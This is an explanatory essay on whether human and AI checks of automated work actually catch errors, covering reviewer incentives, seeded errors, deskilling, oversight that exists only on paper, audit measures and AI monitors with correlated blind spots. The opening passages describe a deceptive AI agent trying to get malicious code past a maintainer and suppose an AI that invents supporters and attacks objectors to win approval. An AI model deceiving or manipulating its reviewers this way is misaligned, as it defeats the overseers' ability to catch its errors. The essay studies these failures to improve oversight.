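This shows that a human checkpoint can sometimes stop a capable and deceptive AI. It can't show how often, because nobody hears about malicious code that a maintainer accepts without noticing. The conditions were also unusually good. The code came from a stranger, anyone could inspect it, and the maintainer could leave it out without consequence. By contrast, an employee who approves payments prepared by her own company's software expects them to be correct, no outsider can see them, and a supplier complains if she holds one up for no reason.

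The agent's behaviour also exposes a gap in the experiments, where none of the machines tried to persuade anyone. The heart-sound AI output only "normal" or "abnormal", and Anthropic's vendor did not disguise its dangerous commands. An AI seeking approval can give reasons, invent supporters and attack whoever objects. In Benk and Miller's study, even an honest explanation moved people's thresholds further than a recommendation alone. Catch rates from experiments with passive errors may therefore overstate how often people would catch an AI that is trying to evade the check.

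## Why do attention and skill fade as AI improves?

Careful checking finds fewer mistakes as machines improve. If software gets one payment in ten wrong, an employee who reviews sixty a day has about six mistakes to find. If it gets one in a thousand wrong, weeks can pass without a mistake, but each payment takes as much effort to review as before. An employee whose pay depends on results then has less reason to make that effort. She also gets less practice at recognising mistakes, so in time she may lose the ability to do it.

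### Why vigilance gets more expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the loss of motivation the "human-AI contracting paradox". According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of their work, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. A company may then rationally delay adopting a better AI, choose a less reliable one to keep staff alert, or drop the human check and accept occasional failures.

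Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, the AI makes an error with probability p. The employee chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs her c(e), and she catches an error with probability q(e). A payment is therefore correct with probability 1 − p × (1 − q(e)).

In their simplest case, q(e) is e and c(e) is e²/2. Suppose the company pays a reward R for each payment that turns out right. A little more effort raises her expected reward at the rate R × p and her cost at the rate e, so she stops when e equals R × p. To get her to catch half of the errors, the company has to set R at 0.5 ÷ p.

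| AI's error rate | Reward per correct payment | Expected pay if she catches half the errors | Expected pay if she approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 4.50 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 49.50 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 499.50 |

Checking always earns her an extra 0.25, which is enough to compensate her for 0.125 of effort. But when the AI errs once in a thousand payments, the company has to pay her almost 500 per payment to create that difference, because nearly all of the money rewards her for payments the AI got right without her. At sixty payments a day, that comes to about 30,000.

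Yin and colleagues prove that if a reward rises linearly with accuracy, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. Expected pay must also grow without limit under more complicated rules that depend only on accuracy, such as bonuses for high scores or for agreeing with other reviewers. The minimum they prove for this general case rises only with the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, 1/p rises a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples. Random audits don't help, since an audited payment is no more likely than any other to contain an error.

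The theorem assumes that pay can't be negative, but the company could instead fine the employee 500 for each error she misses. If one payment in a thousand has an error, she would make the same effort and lose only 0.25 per payment on average. If one in a million does, the fine would have to be 500,000, which few employees could pay. Dismissal and the loss of a professional licence work like fines, but the penalty is limited to what the job or licence is worth.

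The proof also requires a single pay rule to work at every error rate. A company that knows the error rate can do better by paying for whole batches. If the AI makes one error per 1,000 payments, the company could offer a prize of about 824 for each batch of 1,000 payments that all turn out right. In the simple case, this gives the employee the same incentive to catch half the errors, and it costs about 0.50 per payment instead of 500. But an employee who caught half the errors would still lose the prize about four times in ten, and the company would have to find out whether all 1,000 payments were right. The batches also have to grow as errors become rarer, and at one error in a million, she would need more than sixty years to finish one.

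Some evidence suggests that people relax when they have better AI. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. Some had an AI that was right 85 percent of the time, some had one that was right 75 percent of the time, and the rest had none. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the results that recruiters were right in about 74 percent of cases with the better AI, 75 percent with the weaker one and 72 percent alone. Those with the better AI also spent less time and effort on each application. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would hold up in a repeat experiment, but is more optimistic about the finding on effort. Part of the reason for the doubt is that the descriptions of the two systems differed in several ways at once.

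The employer may respond by no longer paying for care at all. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a worker who can make a high effort, which always succeeds, or a low effort, which succeeds with probability q. To get high effort, the employer must pay, for each success, at least

(cost of high effort − cost of low effort) ÷ (1 − q)

Fahn and colleagues argue that AI makes acceptable work much easier but very reliable work only a little easier, so the difference in effort grows. If AI also makes careless work succeed more often, 1 − q shrinks and the pay needed to motivate careful work rises further. The employer may then prefer a low-paid, low-effort job, even when careful work would be worth the effort. Fahn and colleagues base their assumption about effort on studies of writing and customer support, but the shift to worse jobs is a prediction of their model.

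### Rewarding people for finding seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose seeding a share ρ (rho) of payments with errors and paying the employee a bonus b for each seeded error she catches. In the simple case, she chooses an effort of ρ × b. With seeded errors in 5 percent of payments and a bonus of 10, her effort is 0.5, and she catches half of the errors, both real and seeded. The company pays an average of 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 in bonuses per payment, whatever the AI's own error rate. In the accounts department, that means three seeded errors and an average of 15 in bonuses a day.

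This works only if the employee can't tell a seeded error from a real one without checking it. Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make seeded errors convincing. The company can alter correct AI outputs, which is easy to do in large numbers but may produce errors that the AI would never make. Or it can reuse real AI errors that people have already corrected. These look authentic, but the supply is limited and can't include kinds of error that nobody has noticed.

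The 0.25 also leaves out the employee's basic wage, the work of preparing seeds, and the safeguards to stop any seeded payment she releases by mistake. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme only on simulated workers who behave as the theory assumes. Real people may respond less to money, as the small bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment suggests.

#### What airports have learned

Airports already use seeded errors on a large scale. A system called threat image projection inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into some of the X-ray images of baggage that security officers inspect, and the officers receive frequent feedback on what they find. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many airports follow an EU rule requiring officers who find too few of these pictures to retrain and pass a test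 before they resume screening.

In a study at one European airport, officers found 88 percent of the inserted threat images. That is far above the catch rates of people who approve AI's commands, but it covers only inserted images, some of which look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the images. After correcting for the number of missed images in the sample, they found that 34 percent showed an object in an unnatural position or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 percent for loose items in a tray but only 8 percent for bags and suitcases. An officer who learns to recognise fakes could score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

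However, ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had got mock weapons or explosives past US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. The tests covered body searches and other steps as well as X-ray images, so they don't show how many threats the X-ray officers missed. But they do show that a high score on inserted images doesn't guarantee that the whole checkpoint works.

Laboratory experiments offer better evidence that seeds help people detect real targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among similar shapes. Only one in ten of the 250 real searches contained a T. Students found more of these real targets when the researchers mixed in 50 extra searches seeded with a known T. They earned course credit but no bonus for finding the seeds, so seeded errors can help even without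 the payments that Yin and colleagues propose.

But the benefit was narrow. In a second experiment, students searched for two letters, and their improvement on each depended on how often it appeared among the seeds. Eye tracking showed that they looked more often at shapes resembling the commonly seeded letter, without inspecting more of the picture. If the accounts employee's seeds are all changed account numbers, she may get better at noticing those but no better at noticing an invoice for work nobody did.

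### When checking costs more than companies will pay

Seeded errors keep people looking, but reviewers also need the knowledge to recognise what they see. Catalini and colleagues build this into their model of an economy in which people check the work of machines. Each task has a cost to automate, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. It also has a cost to verify:

reviewer's wage × time until the result is known ÷ reviewer's experience

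The wait for a result ranges from milliseconds, for a program that won't compile, to years, for an investment in a new company. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as part of the time review takes because the reviewer remains responsible for any undiscovered error. Experience shortens that time because an expert can often predict the result.

In Catalini and colleagues' model, companies automate a task if a machine can do it for less than a worker's wage, and verify it if the check fits their budget. The model's "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that machines can do affordably minus the share that people can check affordably. Suppose machines can affordably do 60 of 100 tasks and people can affordably check 50. The gap is 10 percentage points. But if only 30 tasks are on both lists, companies can automate 30 tasks that nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge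 that the risk comes from tasks like these, and use the gap as a simpler indicator of it.

Hiring more experienced reviewers may not make checks cheaper, because they are also paid more. If a reviewer with twice the experience takes half the time but earns three times as much per hour, each check costs 50 percent more. Catalini and colleagues call this possibility "verification cost disease". It resembles Baumol's cost disease in that wages rise faster than productivity, although in Baumol's example of a string quartet, productivity doesn't rise. The outcome depends on how much pay rises with experience. If the same reviewer earned only one and a half times as much per hour, each check would cost 25 percent less.

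#### Fewer juniors, fewer future experts

Experience in the model comes from doing the work or practising it, and some of it fades every year:

change in experience = hands-on work + practice − fading rate × experience

Suppose that each year people do 1 unit of hands-on work and lose 10 percent of their experience. Their experience settles at 10 units. If AI takes over four fifths of the work and nobody practises, their experience eventually falls to 2 units, and the cost of each check rises fivefold if wages stay the same. They still have 9.2 units after one year and 4.9 after ten, so a company that tested its reviewers after a year might not notice a problem. To keep experience at 10 units, practice has to replace all of the lost work.

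Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". The accounts employee probably learned to recognise a strange invoice by processing thousands of ordinary ones. If software now processes them, the company has no job in which her successor can learn the same thing.

Experts may also train their own replacements, which Catalini and colleagues call the "codifier's curse". Each time the employee blocks a payment and records her reasons, she creates an example that software can learn from. She could refuse to explain herself, but that would gain her little if another expert sold the same knowledge. A company that only wants to stop fraud may benefit, because the software gets better at finding it. But the employee loses part of her bargaining power and some of the difficult cases that kept her in practice.

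Catalini and colleagues assume these relationships instead of estimating them from data. Experience may fade at a different rate in every job, and nobody knows whether the formula for the cost to verify has the right form. As evidence that junior work is being lost, they cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using US payroll records, that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Fahn and colleagues cite another 2025 study, by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which found that AI chatbots had only modest early effects on the labour market as a whole. Even a clear loss of junior jobs would not prove that the next generation will check work badly, since employers might train them in some other way.

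### Have people lost skills by relying on machines?

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 percent among the 648 patients they examined without AI.

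A fall of 6 percentage points would be serious if lost skill caused it, but the study can't establish that because it compared different patients at different times. The centres also carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found growths in only 25.3 percent of patients in the second period, a lower share than they had found without AI in the first. Since AI usually raises detection in randomised trials, this suggests that something else had changed, such as the mix of patients. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that each doctor had used in more than 2,000 examinations. The doctors may instead have become less attentive without the AI's prompts, which would be easier to reverse than lost skill.

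Airline pilots have long relied on automation. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse at these tasks.

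The study had only 16 pilots and no comparison group that had always flown manually, so it can't measure how much skill automation removed. The pattern it found still matters for human checkpoints, because a reviewer's work is mostly this kind of thinking. The accounts employee is unlikely to forget how to block a payment, but she may lose the habit of asking whether the company ever ordered the goods.

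### Can practice and training keep people capable?

The most direct remedy is to have people do some of the work without AI. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage manual flying when conditions allow, after finding an increase in manual handling errors. Doctors at the Polish centres still examined nearly half of their patients without AI after its introduction, though this was not intended as a remedy. If the fall in detection was due to deskilling, that much practice did not prevent it. For the accounts employee, useful practice would mean checking the original order and invoice and deciding whether to pay before she sees the software's recommendation. If she did this for six of her sixty payments, she could also compare her decisions with the software's.

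Rotating people between tasks mainly helps their attention. Under EU rules, airport officers should not normally review X-ray images for more than 20 minutes at a time. A company could also have reviewers switch every few weeks between checking the work and doing it, which would give them practice. But once software does nearly all the work, reviewers have no other job to rotate into unless the company deliberately keeps one.

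Paid apprenticeship deals with the lack of new experts, but it costs money. Suppose a junior accountant earns 40,000 a year and does routine work worth 45,000 to the company. If software can do that work for 1,000, the company loses 39,000 a year by employing the junior. It may still gain if the junior becomes a good reviewer, but a competitor can hire the reviewer away without having paid for the training. Each company therefore has a reason to let others train people. A levy on all companies that need reviewers, or public money, could solve this. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, already helps hospitals pay to train doctors.

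Simulation lets people practise rare failures without waiting for them to happen. In a 2002 trial with 16 trainee surgeons, Neal Seymour and colleagues found that those who had practised in virtual reality removed gallbladders faster and with far fewer errors than those with only standard training. The trial was small and tested people soon after training, but it shows that simulated practice can carry over to real work. It did not test Catalini's much bolder claim, in MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), that practice with AI could compress years of experience into months.

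Catalini and colleagues argue that if a simulator can reproduce a task perfectly, a machine can learn to do the task too. This is a problem if simulator training is meant to keep people better than machines. It is less of a problem for a reserved task, where the aim is only to keep the person at the checkpoint competent. The more practical difficulty is that a simulator prepares people for the failures its designers thought of, and a new AI system may fail in other ways. Becker's students had the same difficulty with unfamiliar letters.

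## When does human oversight exist only on paper, and what does that cost?

A reviewer who has stopped paying attention or lost her skill can still sign off, so a company's records may look the same whether or not anyone is checking. Oversight can also exist only on paper from the start, if the reviewer never has the time, information or authority the job requires. Banks, insurers and government offices have all been accused of running such checks, and a strike on a school in Iran has raised the question of whether armed forces do too.

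### Foreclosure affidavits that nobody checked

In many US states, a bank has to go to court before it can repossess a home, and it submits an affidavit in which an employee swears to facts such as how much the borrower owes. After the housing crash of the late 2000s, banks needed so many affidavits that employees signed them without checking the facts, a practice known as robo-signing. Automation bias can't explain robo-signing, because the signers were not deferring to an AI.

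One employee at Ally Financial routinely signed 400 affidavits a day without looking at the supporting documents, according to American Banker's *Government Reports Detail Pressure on Foreclosure Workers*. That is one every 72 seconds in an eight-hour day. Mortgage News Daily's *OIG Audit* reports that a manager at Bank of America spent two to three minutes on each document but read only the first paragraph before finding the place to sign. Another manager there signed 67,908 documents in two years, or roughly 135 per working day.

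HUD OIG (2012), the inspector general's office at the US housing department, sampled 21 Wells Fargo loans and found that employees had signed the affidavits for all of them without verifying the facts. Because they hadn't checked the records, they had no grounds for objecting to what they signed. Cases at JPMorgan Chase show that there were errors to catch. American Banker reports that the inspector general found documentation of the amount owed for only four of 36 cases there, and the amount was wrong in three of those four. Four cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but the lack of documentation for the other 32 is a serious problem in itself.

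The banks took most of the blame. Five of them agreed to a $25 billion settlement, most of it in relief for borrowers rather than cash. *HUD Inspector General's Reports on Foreclosure Handling Process* (Stein, 2012) describes the settlement alongside findings of forged signatures and misstated debts, so the amount was not for robo-signing alone. Some employees had reason to think they were doing what the bank wanted. One at Bank of America said her supervisor, a vice president, knew about and approved of notarising documents without the signer present.

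### Insurance claims denied in 1.2 seconds

US health insurers can refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require a company doctor to review the claim first. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the procedures Cigna accepted for that diagnosis. Doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took only 10 seconds.

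ProPublica's figures count only denials, and it could not determine how many claims the system approved, so the figures don't show how often the doctors objected. Cigna sends each doctor a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they cleared these cases.

Cigna disputes much of this. It told ProPublica that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. On its website, Cigna calls the process, PxDx, a simple way to speed up payments to doctors. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, it says that PxDx covers only a small subset of services and that no patient goes without care because of it, since the review happens after treatment. In its answer to a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

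In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a judge of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of that lawsuit proceed. Cigna had argued that PxDx allows its doctors to review claims and approve or deny them. The judge replied that, on the patients' account, which had to be assumed true at that stage, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the software. On the evidence available, the judge also found that Cigna had not used PxDx on the claims of three of the six patients. *Joint Stipulation* (2026), a filing by both sides, gives a trial date of 30 November 2027.

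The lawsuit blames Cigna, but the denial letters carry the names of individual doctors. A doctor who denied about 60,000 claims in one month signed the letter refusing to pay for a patient's $350 blood test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer decided it was necessary, and Cigna paid.

### Polish job centres

In 2014, Poland's labour ministry introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the resulting profile determined what help the person could get. People in the third profile, whom the software rated hardest to place in work, had access to few programmes.

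Clerks had the formal power to change a profile after meeting the person, and the meeting gave them some relevant information. But according to the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon, which studied the system in 2015, they changed the profile in 0.58 percent of cases. The research organisation AlgorithmWatch later attributed this to a lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the software was objective.

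Critics mostly blamed the government. The country's audit office criticised the system, and the Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the government had not given it a proper legal basis. The government abandoned it the following year. Until then, unemployed people bore the consequences of any wrong profile.

### Targets in Iran

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled military system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

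Before a strike, people are supposed to confirm that the target is military and that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. Many teams can work at once and may have prepared targets before the war, so a rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long anyone had to check each target. There is no public figure for the time spent on the Minab target or for how often reviewers rejected what Maven proposed.

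Accounts of what went wrong differ. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

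More than one of these accounts could be partly true. If the intelligence was out of date, the software could have worked as designed and a careful officer could still have approved the strike, because both relied on the same old information. If officers ignored warnings, someone noticed a problem but could not stop the strike. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, Minab can't count as a proven case of oversight that existed only on paper. A human made the final decision, but that doesn't prove the oversight was real, since the same was true of every foreclosure affidavit.

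### Who pays for a check that doesn't work?

Oversight that exists only on paper looks cheap if wages are the only cost counted. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. If a proper review took six minutes, as in the accounts department, the same denials would take 30,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 90 doctors for two months. This saving is the main reason to leave a check as a formality.

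For cheap treatments, though, an honest insurer might simply pay the claim rather than review it properly. ProPublica reports that an ordinary denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to its PxDx list, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Reviewing each claim individually would probably have cost more than it saved. Cigna had previously paid for the test without any review.

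Saving the company time can also cause delays for other people. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal against a PxDx denial. In its Medicare Advantage plans, however, patients appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment and won about 80 percent of those appeals, according to figures a congressional committee chair cited in ProPublica's follow-up report. That doesn't mean 80 percent of all denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and the Medicare decisions concern treatment that has not yet happened. But if few people appeal, a company can make many mistakes without having to correct them.

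#### False assurance

A check that people wrongly trust can be worse than no check. Suppose software prepares 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. The company believes that the accounts employee catches 80 percent of frauds, so it expects 20 to get through. If she catches 5 percent, 95 get through. Without her, the company might have bought better software or held large payments for a day, but it does neither because it relies on her.

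#### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the person in charge of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

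Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, gives an example from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a crime. All three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who cited "sloppy" investigative work and said the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use or supply the system.

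People in such positions may not feel responsible, either. In an experiment on overseeing drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than participants with a choice. This finding is about how people feel, not how well they check. But if a rule relies on a reviewer's sense of responsibility to keep her careful, giving her only one practical option undermines the rule.

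#### Safeguards that nobody builds

The money and political effort spent on a human check could go into other safeguards. JPMorgan Chase needed complete records of what borrowers owed more than it needed another signature. If outdated intelligence caused the Minab strike, a rule that blocked any target without recent imagery might have prevented it. The harm from losing those safeguards is the hardest to prove, because nobody can know which ones an organisation would have built without a check that exists only on paper.

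### Can an oversight rule make a bad system easier to use?

Green argues that requiring human oversight can quiet opposition to a government algorithm without fixing the problems people object to. Governments want algorithms because they expect consistent decisions, while people object that algorithms make errors and ignore individual circumstances. Giving a human the final say appears to answer the objection, so the government can go ahead. But if people can't catch the algorithm's errors, the problem remains. The algorithm's supporters can then blame the human overseer for failures while crediting the software for successes.

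Green's best example is a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to see a computer's estimate of how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. The court worried about errors and bias in the estimates, so it relied on the judges' discretion as a safeguard. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the estimate. As Green points out, if the estimate may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the court's worries still apply.

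Even perfect checking would not address all of Green's concerns. A reviewer who caught every false match would make police facial recognition more accurate, but people who object to mass surveillance would then object to it more. Green would instead require an agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm, with evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and to win public approval before using the algorithm.

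In one counterexample from Green's survey, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of their algorithm's errors. Green supports the claim that oversight rules reduce scrutiny with examples, but does not compare governments that have such rules with governments that don't. The argument is therefore a good reason to demand evidence that a particular check works, but it does not show that every human check makes matters worse.

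Defenders of human checks can reply that a named, responsible person still deters misconduct, because she may refuse to sign something that could end her career and a court can question her later. Robo-signing supports the second point. In 2010, a lawyer defending a homeowner in Maine was able to question one of Ally's signers under oath because he had signed the documents. The signer admitted that he had not checked the facts, which helped expose the practice.

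But the signature did not deter that signer, who had already signed thousands of affidavits. Accountability can even discourage objections if employees have to justify overruling the software but not approving its answer. Naming a person is more likely to deter misconduct if that person can fix the problem. The executive who sets the reviewer's daily quota could also sign, stating that the quota leaves her enough time to check the cases.

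### Four conditions an auditor can test

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) defines effective oversight by its purpose, which it takes to be reducing risk. It argues that a person's oversight is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The table defines each condition and adds measures an auditor could use.

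| Condition | What it means | What an auditor could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a real difference to the system or its effects | Share of her objections that change the outcome; how often a manager reverses them; whether a test objection stops the process in time |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough to recognise a risk and what to do about it | Share of cases in which she opens the original records; how old those records are; share of seeded errors she catches |
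| Self-control | She can choose any available action and carry it out | Time she has per case compared with the time a careful check takes; catch rate at the start and end of a shift |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests | Targets and bonuses for speed; extra work needed to object; what happened to the last people who objected |

A stop button that isn't connected to anything gives a reviewer what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". Their self-control condition covers more than willpower. A reviewer also fails to meet it if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, and in that case the fault lies with the job.

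On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The account also explains why a moral crumple zone is unfair, since the organisation holds someone responsible who lacks at least one of these three things.

All four conditions have to hold at once. If each held in 80 percent of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 41 percent. An auditor who tests only whether the stop button works could miss most of the failures. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors could refuse to sign a denial, but they did not see the patient's file and their scorecards tracked speed. The Polish clerks met the people they were profiling, but feared their supervisors' reaction if they changed a profile.

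Time per case is the easiest of these measures to collect, but it needs a standard of comparison. An auditor could set one by timing experienced reviewers who have the full file and no quota. If they need six minutes and the staff have 1.2 seconds, the staff have about 0.3 percent of the time they need. Review time is still imperfect evidence of an adequate review, because a simple case can be reviewed quickly and a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else.

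Giving people a little more time may not be enough if the task is badly designed. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clearer role, more insight into the AI's strengths and weaknesses, and a chance to contribute something meaningful. The study collected opinions in small workshops, so it can't show whether reviewers would catch more errors with a better design, but it suggests what an auditor should ask them about.

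### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

Like the 97 percent approval rate in Claude Code, the Polish clerks' 0.58 percent doesn't prove that anyone was careless, because an override rate depends on both the software and the person:

override rate = error rate × share of errors caught + (1 − error rate) × share of correct answers wrongly changed

Suppose two offices each handle 10,000 cases and overrule the software in 60 of them.

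| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the software gets wrong | 60 | 2,000 |
| Errors the staff correct | 50 | 50 |
| Correct answers the staff change by mistake | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Share of errors caught | 83% | 2.5% |
| Errors that remain | 10 | 1,950 |

Office A has an excellent check and Office B has almost none, yet their override rates are identical. An auditor can tell them apart by having independent experts rejudge a random sample of the cases that staff approved, using the full file but without seeing the software's answer. In a sample of 200, the experts should find about 39 errors from Office B and most likely none from Office A.

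This requires some agreement on what counts as an error. For a payment, the auditor can check whether the company ordered the goods. The right Polish profile depended on a judgement about what help a person needed, so the auditor would have to compare the clerk's decision with those of several experienced caseworkers. Official figures can also miss informal corrections, because a clerk who disagreed with a profile could have recorded an answer differently to get another one without a formal override.

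A high override rate doesn't prove that oversight works either. Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really deciding. But US judges often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing defendants before trial, and the evidence Green cites suggests that these overrides typically make the outcome worse. If the accounts department required its employee to block at least 5 percent of payments, she could meet the target by delaying three good payments a day.

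## Can AI do the checking and leave people the final word?

If people check routine cases badly, a company can give most of the checking to a second AI, which reviews everything the first one does, passes what looks right and refers the rest to a person. In a more radical version, people only set the rules, and AI applies them to every case. Much of this already happens. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says it is typical for one advanced AI agent to review another's actions and the text in which the other agent plans them.

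Catalini and colleagues advise companies to organise work as a "sandwich", in which people set the goal, machines do the work, and people check the result and answer for it. They also call this arrangement fragile, because fewer and fewer people would be responsible for more and more output.

### What AI review would change in the accounts department

AI has had higher measured catch rates than people for routine actions. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, an AI classifier blocked 89 percent of dangerous commands, while human testers blocked 13.6 percent. Suppose those rates held for a company that makes 60,000 payments a day, 60 of them fraudulent, and that the AI also mistakenly flagged one in 200 good payments.

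| | People review every payment | AI reviews, people see what it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Payments people review each day | 60,000 | about 353 |
| Employees needed, at 60 payments each | 1,000 | 6 |
| Share of those payments that are fraudulent | 0.1% | 15% |
| Frauds stopped | 8 | up to 53 |

Because fraud is 150 times as common among the payments they see, the employees should also find it easier to stay alert.

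The last figure is "up to 53" because employees can still release payments the AI flagged. Anthropic's testers approved 85 percent of the commands that the classifier would have blocked. If employees released flagged payments at the same rate, they would let through 45 of the 53 frauds, and the company would be no safer than before. They would probably do better, because they would see a warning and the testers did not. The company could also make flagged payments harder to release than to refuse, for example by blocking them until someone has called the supplier on a number from an old contract.

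The other seven frauds never reach a person. How much they matter depends on whether anything else in the process would catch them.

### Mistakes that two models share

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two systems can miss the same kinds of errors. Suppose the first AI makes 1,000 errors and each AI reviewer misses 10 percent of them. The table shows how many errors remain if reviewers miss them independently, and how many remain if every model misses the same 50.

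| AI reviewers | Errors left if reviewers fail independently | Errors left if all of them miss the same 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 53 |
| 3 | 1 | 50 |

The blind spot doesn't affect the total when there is only one reviewer. The false confidence comes from adding a second and third reviewer and multiplying their miss rates. It can also come from testing a reviewer on errors that people invented, which may not include the kind that models overlook.

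Two studies from 2025 suggest that AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues) also found that mistakes became more similar as models improved, and that models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

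Neither result measures how often a reviewing model passes another model's actual error, which is the number a company needs. Recognising a mistake can be easier than avoiding it, and some wrong options mislead people as well as models. Both studies also predate the current models. Still, they are good evidence against treating a second developer's model as an independent check. A check that uses different information, such as the supplier's own record of its account number, is safer.

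### How well do people judge with an AI's help?

The cases an AI refers to people will often be the hardest ones, and people may have to judge them with an AI's answer on the screen. Researchers on "scalable oversight" study how a person, or a weaker AI, could reliably supervise a system that knows more. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two scalable oversight experiments in which people were told that the AI was right most of the time, but not always.

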